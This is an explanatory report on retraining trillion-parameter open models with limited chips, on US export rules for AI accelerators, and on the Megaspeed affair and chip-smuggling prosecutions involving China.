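|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
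| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the first row of W was (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), it becomes (0.6, 0.5, 0.7). Six trained numbers produce nine changes, but every row of changes must be a multiple of the same row. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A typical 3,584 by 3,072 expert matrix in K3 has 11 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 213,000, or 2% as many.

Training an adapter takes less memory than training the whole model because only the adapter's weights need gradients, high-precision copies and running averages. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a rank-32 adapter in which all the experts in a layer share one of the two small matrices. That leaves about 24 billion numbers to train in the experts, under 1% of the model. At 16 bytes each, they take 390 gigabytes. Adding K3's 1,561-gigabyte file brings the total to about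 1.95 terabytes, which requires 25 H100s before counting working memory, compared with 20 to hold the weights for inference.

LMSYS used far more memory than that. Its training program expanded K3's parameters to 16 bits and took up about 155 gibibytes on each of 64 GB300s, or 10.7 terabytes in all. A state with less memory would have to keep the parameters at 4 bits during training, which requires more specialised software.

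An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a state that wants to switch to a better model has to train a new adapter.

### How close adapters come to full fine-tuning

For small and medium-sized training sets, adapters seem to do about as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, compared the two on several Llama and Qwen models, using adapters of ranks 1 to 512. Adapters learned as well from each example as full fine-tuning until they ran out of capacity, provided they covered the expert or equivalent layers and not only the attention layers. The company Baseten (2025) similarly found that, on a clinical note-writing task, adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind.

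Adapters compare less favourably with full fine-tuning when the model needs larger changes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Rank 256 closed the gap when the researchers trained the model on instructions, but not when they continued its original training on large amounts of text. The review also warns that some earlier reports of equal performance used the same test data both to choose the best version of a model and to score it.

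LMSYS's adapter for K3 could store very roughly 48 billion tokens of ordinary text. Thinking Machines cites research showing that models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. Ten thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each total 50 million tokens, far below this limit. A collection of 100 billion tokens in a new language would exceed it, although a model does not have to memorise a text to learn from it.

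Adapting the model to a new language may therefore be the hardest of the likely retraining tasks. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* recommends adapters for tone, format and tool use, and full fine-tuning for a new language or field. Fireworks sells both services, but its advice fits the experiments. Adapters may also struggle with an unfamiliar script because they can leave unchanged the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, as they did in the runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes. An adapter should be enough for an agency that only wants reports in its own format and whose language the model already reads well.

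### Fine-tuning with gaming cards

KTransformers, the program that splits a model between an accelerator and ordinary memory, can now also train adapters. *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*, by the program's developers at KVCache-AI, describes training a rank-8 adapter for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 on two gaming cards with 48 gigabytes each. The run used 70 gigabytes of memory on the cards and 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory. V3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from an African medical dataset rose from 58% to 79% after fine-tuning.

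Training ran at 40 tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens take seven hours, and 10,000 examples of 512 tokens take about a day and a half. The 100-billion-token language collection would take about 78 years. KVCache-AI used at most about 20,000 examples and presents its results as evidence that the method works, without claiming that they generalize.

K3 would need over 5 terabytes of ordinary memory at the same precision. Because it uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as V3, it might train at about 14 tokens a second. An agency with no data-centre chips could still teach a very large model a new format or a narrow skill if it had a few million tokens of examples and could accept slow training.

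### Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to improve reasoning, programming and tool use. It suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or an intrusion succeeds. It is less suited to intelligence assessments, which are harder to score automatically.

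Adapters work especially well for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. It attributes this to how little information the adapter has to store, since an attempt thousands of tokens long may produce only a right-or-wrong score, which carries about one bit. One of its experiments used 320,000 attempts, which provided about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters. In *SRPO* (2026), which tests a training method for long reasoning tasks, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on a mathematics competition test with about a third of the memory.

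But if each attempt teaches the model so little, training requires a great many of them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million attempts. At 4,000 tokens each, that would be 21 billion tokens. In the document test described earlier, a B200 running V4-Pro generated 300 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the attempts would take about 20,000 chip-hours, which is 51 days on 16 chips, 13 days on 64, or less than a day on 1,000. Training all of V4-Pro's parameters on the same tokens would take only about 5,000 H100-hours, because chips can process a finished text all at once but must generate it one token at a time. Larger batches could speed up generation, but it would probably still take most of the time.

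Quantisation reduces the hardware this requires. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek generated the attempts directly with 4-bit weights. Feng and Bertoncini did the same with K3 on two B300 servers, where 16-bit weights would have needed four. The mismatch with the training program was about the same either way.

Smaller runs can still be useful. Mind Lab, a research group that includes Jiang, trained an adapter for Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning on 64 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. According to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, the results came close to those of full training with about 10% of the resources. LMSYS trained K3 on its 64 GB300s for 12 hours, during which the model made fewer than 4,000 attempts. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics test rose from 13 to 23. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, so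 some of the gain may have come from K3 learning to finish sooner rather than to reason better.

The method also takes skill. Jiang points out that the program that writes the attempts and the one that trains on them calculate slightly differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert, so the training program may adjust parts of the model that had no role in the answer. To fix this, Mind Lab recorded which experts each token used and replayed those choices in training.

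### What a given number of chips allows

Once the model fits in memory, the number of chips determines how long training takes. Full fine-tuning needs about six operations per active parameter for each token, and adapter training needs about four. The table applies these figures to V4-Pro, assuming each H100 runs at about a third of its top speed. *SLAI T-Rex* reached that fraction of top speed with V4-Pro on Huawei chips, after starting at 12%.

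| Training text | Adapter on 64 H100s | Full fine-tuning on 400 H100s | Full fine-tuning on 4,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens, or 10,000 long examples | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | seconds |
| 100 billion tokens, or a large collection in one language | 10 days | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| 10 trillion tokens, close to training a new model | 3 years | 8 months | 25 days |

A state with a few dozen accelerators can teach a trillion-parameter model the state's own formats, terminology and specialised tasks, and run modest reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning to teach the model a poorly covered language takes hundreds of accelerators, or perhaps a hundred with a lot of ordinary memory. A state needs thousands to train on trillions of tokens within weeks, or to run several large reinforcement-learning experiments at once, as developers do when they don't yet know which training method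 will work.

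## The United States rules: which chips are barred, for whom and in what quantity

A state needs about 16 H200s to run one copy of Kimi K3, and hundreds of H100s to retrain all of its parameters. Whether the state can buy these chips under US law depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate and where the buyer is headquartered. None of the rules limits a chip's memory, although memory determines whether a copy of the model fits on the chips.

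### How a chip comes under control

BIS rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives practically the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format. Data-centre chips come under the strictest control at 4,800 TPP or more.

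If this were the only limit, a manufacturer could get around it by selling several small chips, each below 4,800 TPP, for the buyer to link. BIS therefore also divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres to get its *performance density*. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. For any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more, the limit drops to 1,600 TPP. A second tier covers chips with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2.

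Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just outside both tiers. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is 2.9. The formula leaves out memory size and speed, so Nvidia could give the chip more and faster memory than the H100 has. Seventeen H20s can hold K3's weights, but their combined TPP is lower than that of three H100s, which could hold about a seventh of the weights.

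Since December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) has controlled high-bandwidth memory separately from processors. It covers stacks sold on their own that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. Memory mounted beside a processor is subject to the rules for that processor, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s with their memory attached while Chinese chipmakers lost access to the same stacks.

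BIS controls Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through a foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The rule applies if a chip meets the performance thresholds and the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. A Malaysian dealer therefore needs an American licence to resell an H100 server to an Iranian buyer, even if neither the dealer nor the server has ever been in the United States. On the same basis, BIS has issued guidance on the use of Huawei's Ascend chips.

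The thresholds have changed several times, often after Nvidia designed a chip to fit them. The first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that had both at least 4,800 TPP and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), in force since 17 November 2023, dropped the link test and added a density test, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

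### The January 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security put that announcement into law in January 2026. Its rule moves a chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth was not a formal criterion in the 2023 thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | Exports to China |
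|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 180 GB | 8,000 GB/s | presumed denial |

Exporters have to declare a chip's memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on it. Eight MI325Xs have 2,048 gigabytes of memory, enough for K3's weights, the working space and about 180 gigabytes of caches. A Chinese buyer with a licence could therefore run K3 on one server that meets both performance limits, if AMD's software supports the model well on that chip.

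An applicant has to meet a number of conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and production for China must not take factory capacity from them.
- Total exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
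- The buyer must vet anyone who uses the chips remotely. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.
- The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. These parties may not have remote access either.

The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first go to an American laboratory for the required testing, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive.

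For a state that wants to host its own model, the ban on military users is probably the most important condition. BIS's regulations define a military end user to include the national police and government intelligence organisations as well as the armed forces. Under this rule, a Chinese police bureau therefore cannot lawfully get H200s or rent time on a licensed cloud company's H200s. The ban does not apply to a city's tax office or health bureau. Chinese companies do the vetting, so BIS depends largely on them to enforce the distinction.

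US officials seem to have been eager to approve H200 sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. The government cleared sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Few chips shipped in the first eight months. Then ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. That many could run about 625 copies of K3 at 16 chips each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It also reports that Nvidia's interim chief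 executive, Colette Kress, announced in November that shipments had stopped, but gave no reason.

Beijing has been a larger obstacle than American law to H200s reaching mainland data centres. It has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and according to AsiaOne about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for Chinese permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a fraction of an H200's usual price, so Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales. If they all left the United States under the January rule, Nvidia must also have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

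### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The January rule does not relax controls on the other states in Country Group D:5. Applications to send them an H200 still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to supply a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. The performance thresholds matter less for Russia, Iran and North Korea, because US law also restricts their access to far slower equipment.

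For cards that are not designed or marketed for data centres, only the 4,800 TPP limit applies, not the density tests. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card exceeds that limit, at about 6,700 TPP, but an exception in the 2023 rule lets sellers ship such cards to China after notifying BIS. Nvidia instead introduced the RTX 5090 D, a Chinese version with about 4,750 TPP and the same 32 gigabytes of memory. A Chinese agency could buy large numbers of these cards without a licence, although links between them would be slow.

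| Equipment | China | Russia | Iran and North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | presumed denial | presumed denial | presumed denial |
| Nvidia H200 | case by case | presumed denial | presumed denial |
| RTX 5090 | notice to BIS, or a licence | licence, normally refused | licence, normally refused |
| Gaming card below 4,800 TPP | no licence | licence, normally refused | licence, normally refused |
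| Server without accelerators | no licence | licence, normally refused | licence, normally refused |

The column for China describes an ordinary civilian buyer. For the Chinese armed forces and national police, the military end-user rule also requires a licence for many common computers and electronic parts.

Russia's column reflects the fact that exporting anything on the Commerce Control List to Russia requires a licence. This includes the entries for ordinary computers, which exporters to most countries can ignore. The special foreign direct product rules for Russia and Iran cover many computers and components as well as advanced chips.

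North Korea also faces a ban that does not depend on American law. In December 2017, UN Security Council Resolution 2397 prohibited every member state from supplying it with machinery and electrical equipment in two broad customs categories, which include computers, graphics cards and chips. A Chinese shop that sells a Chinese-made server to Pyongyang breaks the resolution even if the server contains no American technology.

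These bans cover the cheap hardware described earlier for running a large model, such as a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and one accelerator. A civilian agency in China needs permission only for the accelerator, while one in the other three states would have to evade controls on both the accelerator and the server. Servers are much harder to police than accelerators, though, because manufacturers sell them in large numbers and few sellers ask what a customer will run on them.

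### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The owner of a data centre in Malaysia had to comply with the rules when buying chips, but could then rent them to a customer in Beijing.

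The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment.

One part adds a licence requirement for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of doing this. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

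The other part concerns data centres anywhere outside the D:5 countries that serve customers from those countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so a Chinese company might get permission to rent B300s that it has almost no chance of buying. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

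An allowance of 12 million TPP covers about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. At 24 H100s per copy, those chips could run some 30 copies of Kimi K3. H200s have the same TPP but more memory, so the same allowance covers 47 copies at 16 chips each. At the speed vessl measured for eight users, those 47 copies would write about 1.1 billion tokens a day, or the length of 160,000 ten-page letters. That would be enough for many government departments, but not for screening all the messages in a large country.

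The allowance also slightly exceeds the 700 or so H100s that full fine-tuning of K3 would probably need. The same 700 chips could train all the parameters of the smaller DeepSeek V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens of text in about a day and a half. But training a model of K3's size from scratch on 30 trillion tokens would take 760 H100s well over two years.

Judging by these numbers, the rule seems aimed mainly at the training of new frontier models. Its summary describes the goal as making it harder for such companies to train advanced models. The text later refers to "training or running" them, but a threshold high enough to allow dozens of copies of the best open model can do little to limit running them.

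The counting method also favours inference over training. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work and data as a unit. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so splitting them among unconnected sites would ruin the training run. Copies of a finished model do not need to communicate, so a customer could rent 20 copies in each of five unrelated data centres and get the same output as from 100 in one place. But the threshold appears to cover all of a data centre's D:5 customers together, so several Chinese tenants might use up one site's allowance between them.

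It is uncertain whether a ministry or police force counts as a customer under the rule. The summary refers to "companies", which a ministry is not, but the description of the new licence requirement refers to "an entity". BIS generally uses "entity" broadly, and its Entity List includes universities and the police of Xinjiang, so the agency would probably argue that government bodies count. A data centre that assumed otherwise and served a foreign ministry above the threshold would be taking a considerable legal risk.

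Other prohibitions apply no matter how few chips the customer rents. In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters may need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they know that it will train models for D:5 customers to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Treasury sanctions forbid American companies to provide almost any service to Iran or North Korea. An American cloud company could not, for example, lawfully rent even one H100 to the Iranian interior ministry. The sanctions also forbid any service to the Russian ministries and security agencies on Treasury's sanctions list.

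A foreign cloud company has more freedom but may face sanctions itself if it helps such customers. The least restricted case seems to be a Chinese civilian agency renting enough chips from a company in a third country to run a few dozen copies of a model. Renting abroad suits retraining on harmless text better than work on confidential files.

The legal position of older rental contracts is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deployments contestable. The rule could also change after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

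### Why the weights are free to export

US export regulations do not apply to published information and software, which normally includes anything its owner makes available to the public without restrictions, for instance by posting it on an open website. The exemption is much older than today's AI models and applies no matter who downloads the material. A government office in Tehran does not need a licence from BIS to download Llama from a public site, and Meta does not need one to post it there.

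The AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights, category 4E091, would also have excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The rule would also have covered certain closed weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. The November 2026 rule removed the category. Developers still guard their closed weights, mainly for commercial and security reasons.

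The January 2026 rule does cover weights. If a Chinese buyer of H200s rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on weights trained on those chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and publishing it, because publication passes the weights to everyone. The rule does not mention publication, and BIS would find it hard to prove which chips a company had used. If BIS enforced the literal reading, fewer new open models might reach Russia, Iran and North Korea, but models already online would not be restricted.

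An American engineer who installed Kimi K3 for an Iranian ministry would break Treasury sanctions by providing a service, even though the ministry could download the files without help.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The November rule limits some of the same use indirectly, by restricting the export or transfer of the chips. A law that covered the rental itself would give BIS a firmer basis and let it set a lower threshold without having to show that anyone had moved a chip.

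The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to two in January 2026, shortly after BIS became willing to license the H200 for China. The bill would mostly affect China, because it is the only one of these states for which BIS is willing to license such chips.

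The MATCH Act would press allied countries, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. At first, this would have little effect on Chinese agencies that host models on imported Nvidia chips. The risk would be greater for agencies that rely on Huawei accelerators, because Huawei's Chinese suppliers still use foreign machines to make them.

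## Megaspeed and the smuggling prosecutions: how many barred chips reach China

Nvidia chips that US law bars from China are reaching the country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, but he did not give a number.

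A Chinese company can remotely use a chip that stays in Malaysia, or it can use one that someone has moved to Shanghai. Remote use was legal as long as the chip's owner was not a Chinese company, until the November 2026 rule limited it. Moving a barred chip to Shanghai without a licence was always illegal. The difference matters as much for self-hosting as it does for legality, because renting chips abroad is a poor way to process secret files and exposes the contract to American pressure.

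### Megaspeed's rise

Three people with direct knowledge told The Information that Nvidia's sales staff introduced the Chinese technology company Alibaba to Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, a few months before the first chip controls took effect in 2022 (*Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*). Megaspeed began as an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

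In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore company. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, takes these dates from the New York Times and adds that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running data centres. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, about the price of a dozen AI servers.

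Much of Megaspeed's later funding appears to be linked to Alibaba. Alibaba lent to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in 2024, according to Financial Times findings summarised in China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026), and people familiar with Megaspeed described Alibaba as its largest client. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has spent $4.6 to $4.8 billion on more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was formally Singaporean.

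A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the US government's timeline of what followed. Commerce began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. A week before the statement, the New York Times had published a less flattering account, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*.

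Megaspeed kept importing chips after the listing. Malaysian trade records show it imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Those chips could run about 2,200 copies of Kimi K3, at eight chips per copy. McGuire suspects some of the later chips came from Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. US rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, and CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies at least two such Nvidia customers in California.

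### Whether Megaspeed's chips reached China

Trade records can show that chips arrived in Malaysia, but the claim that Megaspeed's network sent chips on to China rests on press investigations. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for exporting such chips to China, so they are unlikely to have arrived lawfully.

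The largest allegation comes from The Information, which found that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 barred chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, through companies centred on Shanghai Century Litong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. That is far more than Megaspeed's reported purchases, so if the number is right, either most of the chips came through other companies or Megaspeed bought more than reporters know. At $7.5 billion, the chips would have cost about $31,000 each, which is a believable price but not evidence of where they ended up.

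US authorities have publicly alleged less. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies as part of Alibaba. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations in the United States and Singapore were still open on 24 November.

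Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count would help a great deal in estimating how many chips have reached China, because it would show how many are still in Southeast Asian data centres.

The remaining dispute is over who owned Megaspeed. If it was really a Chinese company with a Singaporean address, sellers needed a licence to supply its chips even if the chips never left Malaysia. McGuire treats ownership and diversion as separate questions, and says investigators still have to find out whether Nvidia knew the answer to either.

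### Nvidia's answers

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. That appears to conflict with what it told Bloomberg in November 2025, which was that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Megaspeed was also still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner a year later.

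Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Stanciuc notes that Nvidia declined to comment on the visits. The gap may come from poor bookkeeping rather than smuggling, but 50,000 chips could host more than 1,500 copies of K3, even if all of them were H100s.

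In his written testimony for the Senate hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He told senators that diversion seems to happen after computer makers have built the chips into servers and sold them, and that these later buyers are not his customers. Nvidia was still investigating several firms linked to Megaspeed.

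The hearing also covered his acknowledged affair with Alice Huang. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. He says he never gave her confidential information. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. McGuire calls the case at least a massive compliance failure.

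### The prosecutions

The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since the current administration began in January 2025. The table covers four American cases and one from Taiwan. Its figures come from two summaries of the court papers, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) and *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). The last column is an estimate of how many copies of K3 the hardware could run, at 32 A100s or H100s, 16 H200s or B200s, or 8 B300s per copy. Where prosecutors give only a dollar value, the estimate assumes a price of $30,000 per chip or $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, with two servers per copy.

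| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status | Copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, Florida (Janford Realtor) | 400 A100s exported, $3.89 million received from China | charged November 2025 | about 12 |
| Houston, Texas (Hao Global) | $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | company and owner pleaded guilty | 170 to 330 |
| Super Micro servers | $510 million of servers sent on to China | one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large | 510 to 850 |
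| Los Angeles (Earthmade Computer) | $300 million of servers | charged October 2026 | 300 to 500 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China | nine people indicted in August | 74 |

The Tampa figure assumes the 80-gigabyte version of the A100. Agents in the Tampa case also stopped a shipment of 50 H200s, enough for three copies.

The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan office head Steven Chang and the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. That company then allegedly sent at least $510 million worth to China. This figure covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025, so the full amount may be much higher.

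Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, and American authorities have not arrested him. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

The case also casts doubt on server counts from inspections. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's sites. According to the indictment, inspectors saw units that did not work, and the real servers had already gone to China. If that is true, inspectors can count the expected number of servers while the chips are in another country, which is a reason for caution about Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed.

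The Justice Department announced the guilty pleas in the Houston case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Some of the chips in the case were H200s, so a civilian Chinese buyer might now get a licence for the same product.

Even a small smuggling case can provide substantial hosting capacity. The 74 servers in the Keelung indictment contain 592 chips, which would be a minor purchase for a frontier laboratory, but each server has enough memory for a whole copy of K3. In OpenZeka's test, 64 people used one such server at once, each with short questions and answers, so 74 servers could handle about 4,700 people at once.

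Court papers usually trace the chips as far as China but give less detail about who finally used them. Some barred buyers have obtained chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by universities on the US blacklist.

### Estimates of the total

No US agency appears to have published an estimate of total chip smuggling into China. Adding up the prosecutions would give far too low a figure if most smugglers go undetected. Dennis's total of $974 million for four cases also mixes completed exports, attempts and payments.

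In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The researchers relied largely on press reports of individual deals and on resellers' accounts, and had to judge how much of the trade such evidence misses. The total is near the bottom of the range if reporters hear about half of the large deals, and near the top if they hear about one in thirty.

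Epoch AI later estimated the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a middle value of about 660,000, using evidence about diverted shipments and resale inside China. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so one smuggled B200 counts as more than two of them. Epoch's numbers are higher partly for that reason and partly because they cover several years, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

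A Financial Times investigation in July 2025 concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of barred Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Servers with eight B200s were selling there for about $490,000, or $61,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 B200s, and a year at the same rate would bring in the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s. This rough figure is close to CNAS's middle estimate for the year before, although the newspaper presumably missed some sales.

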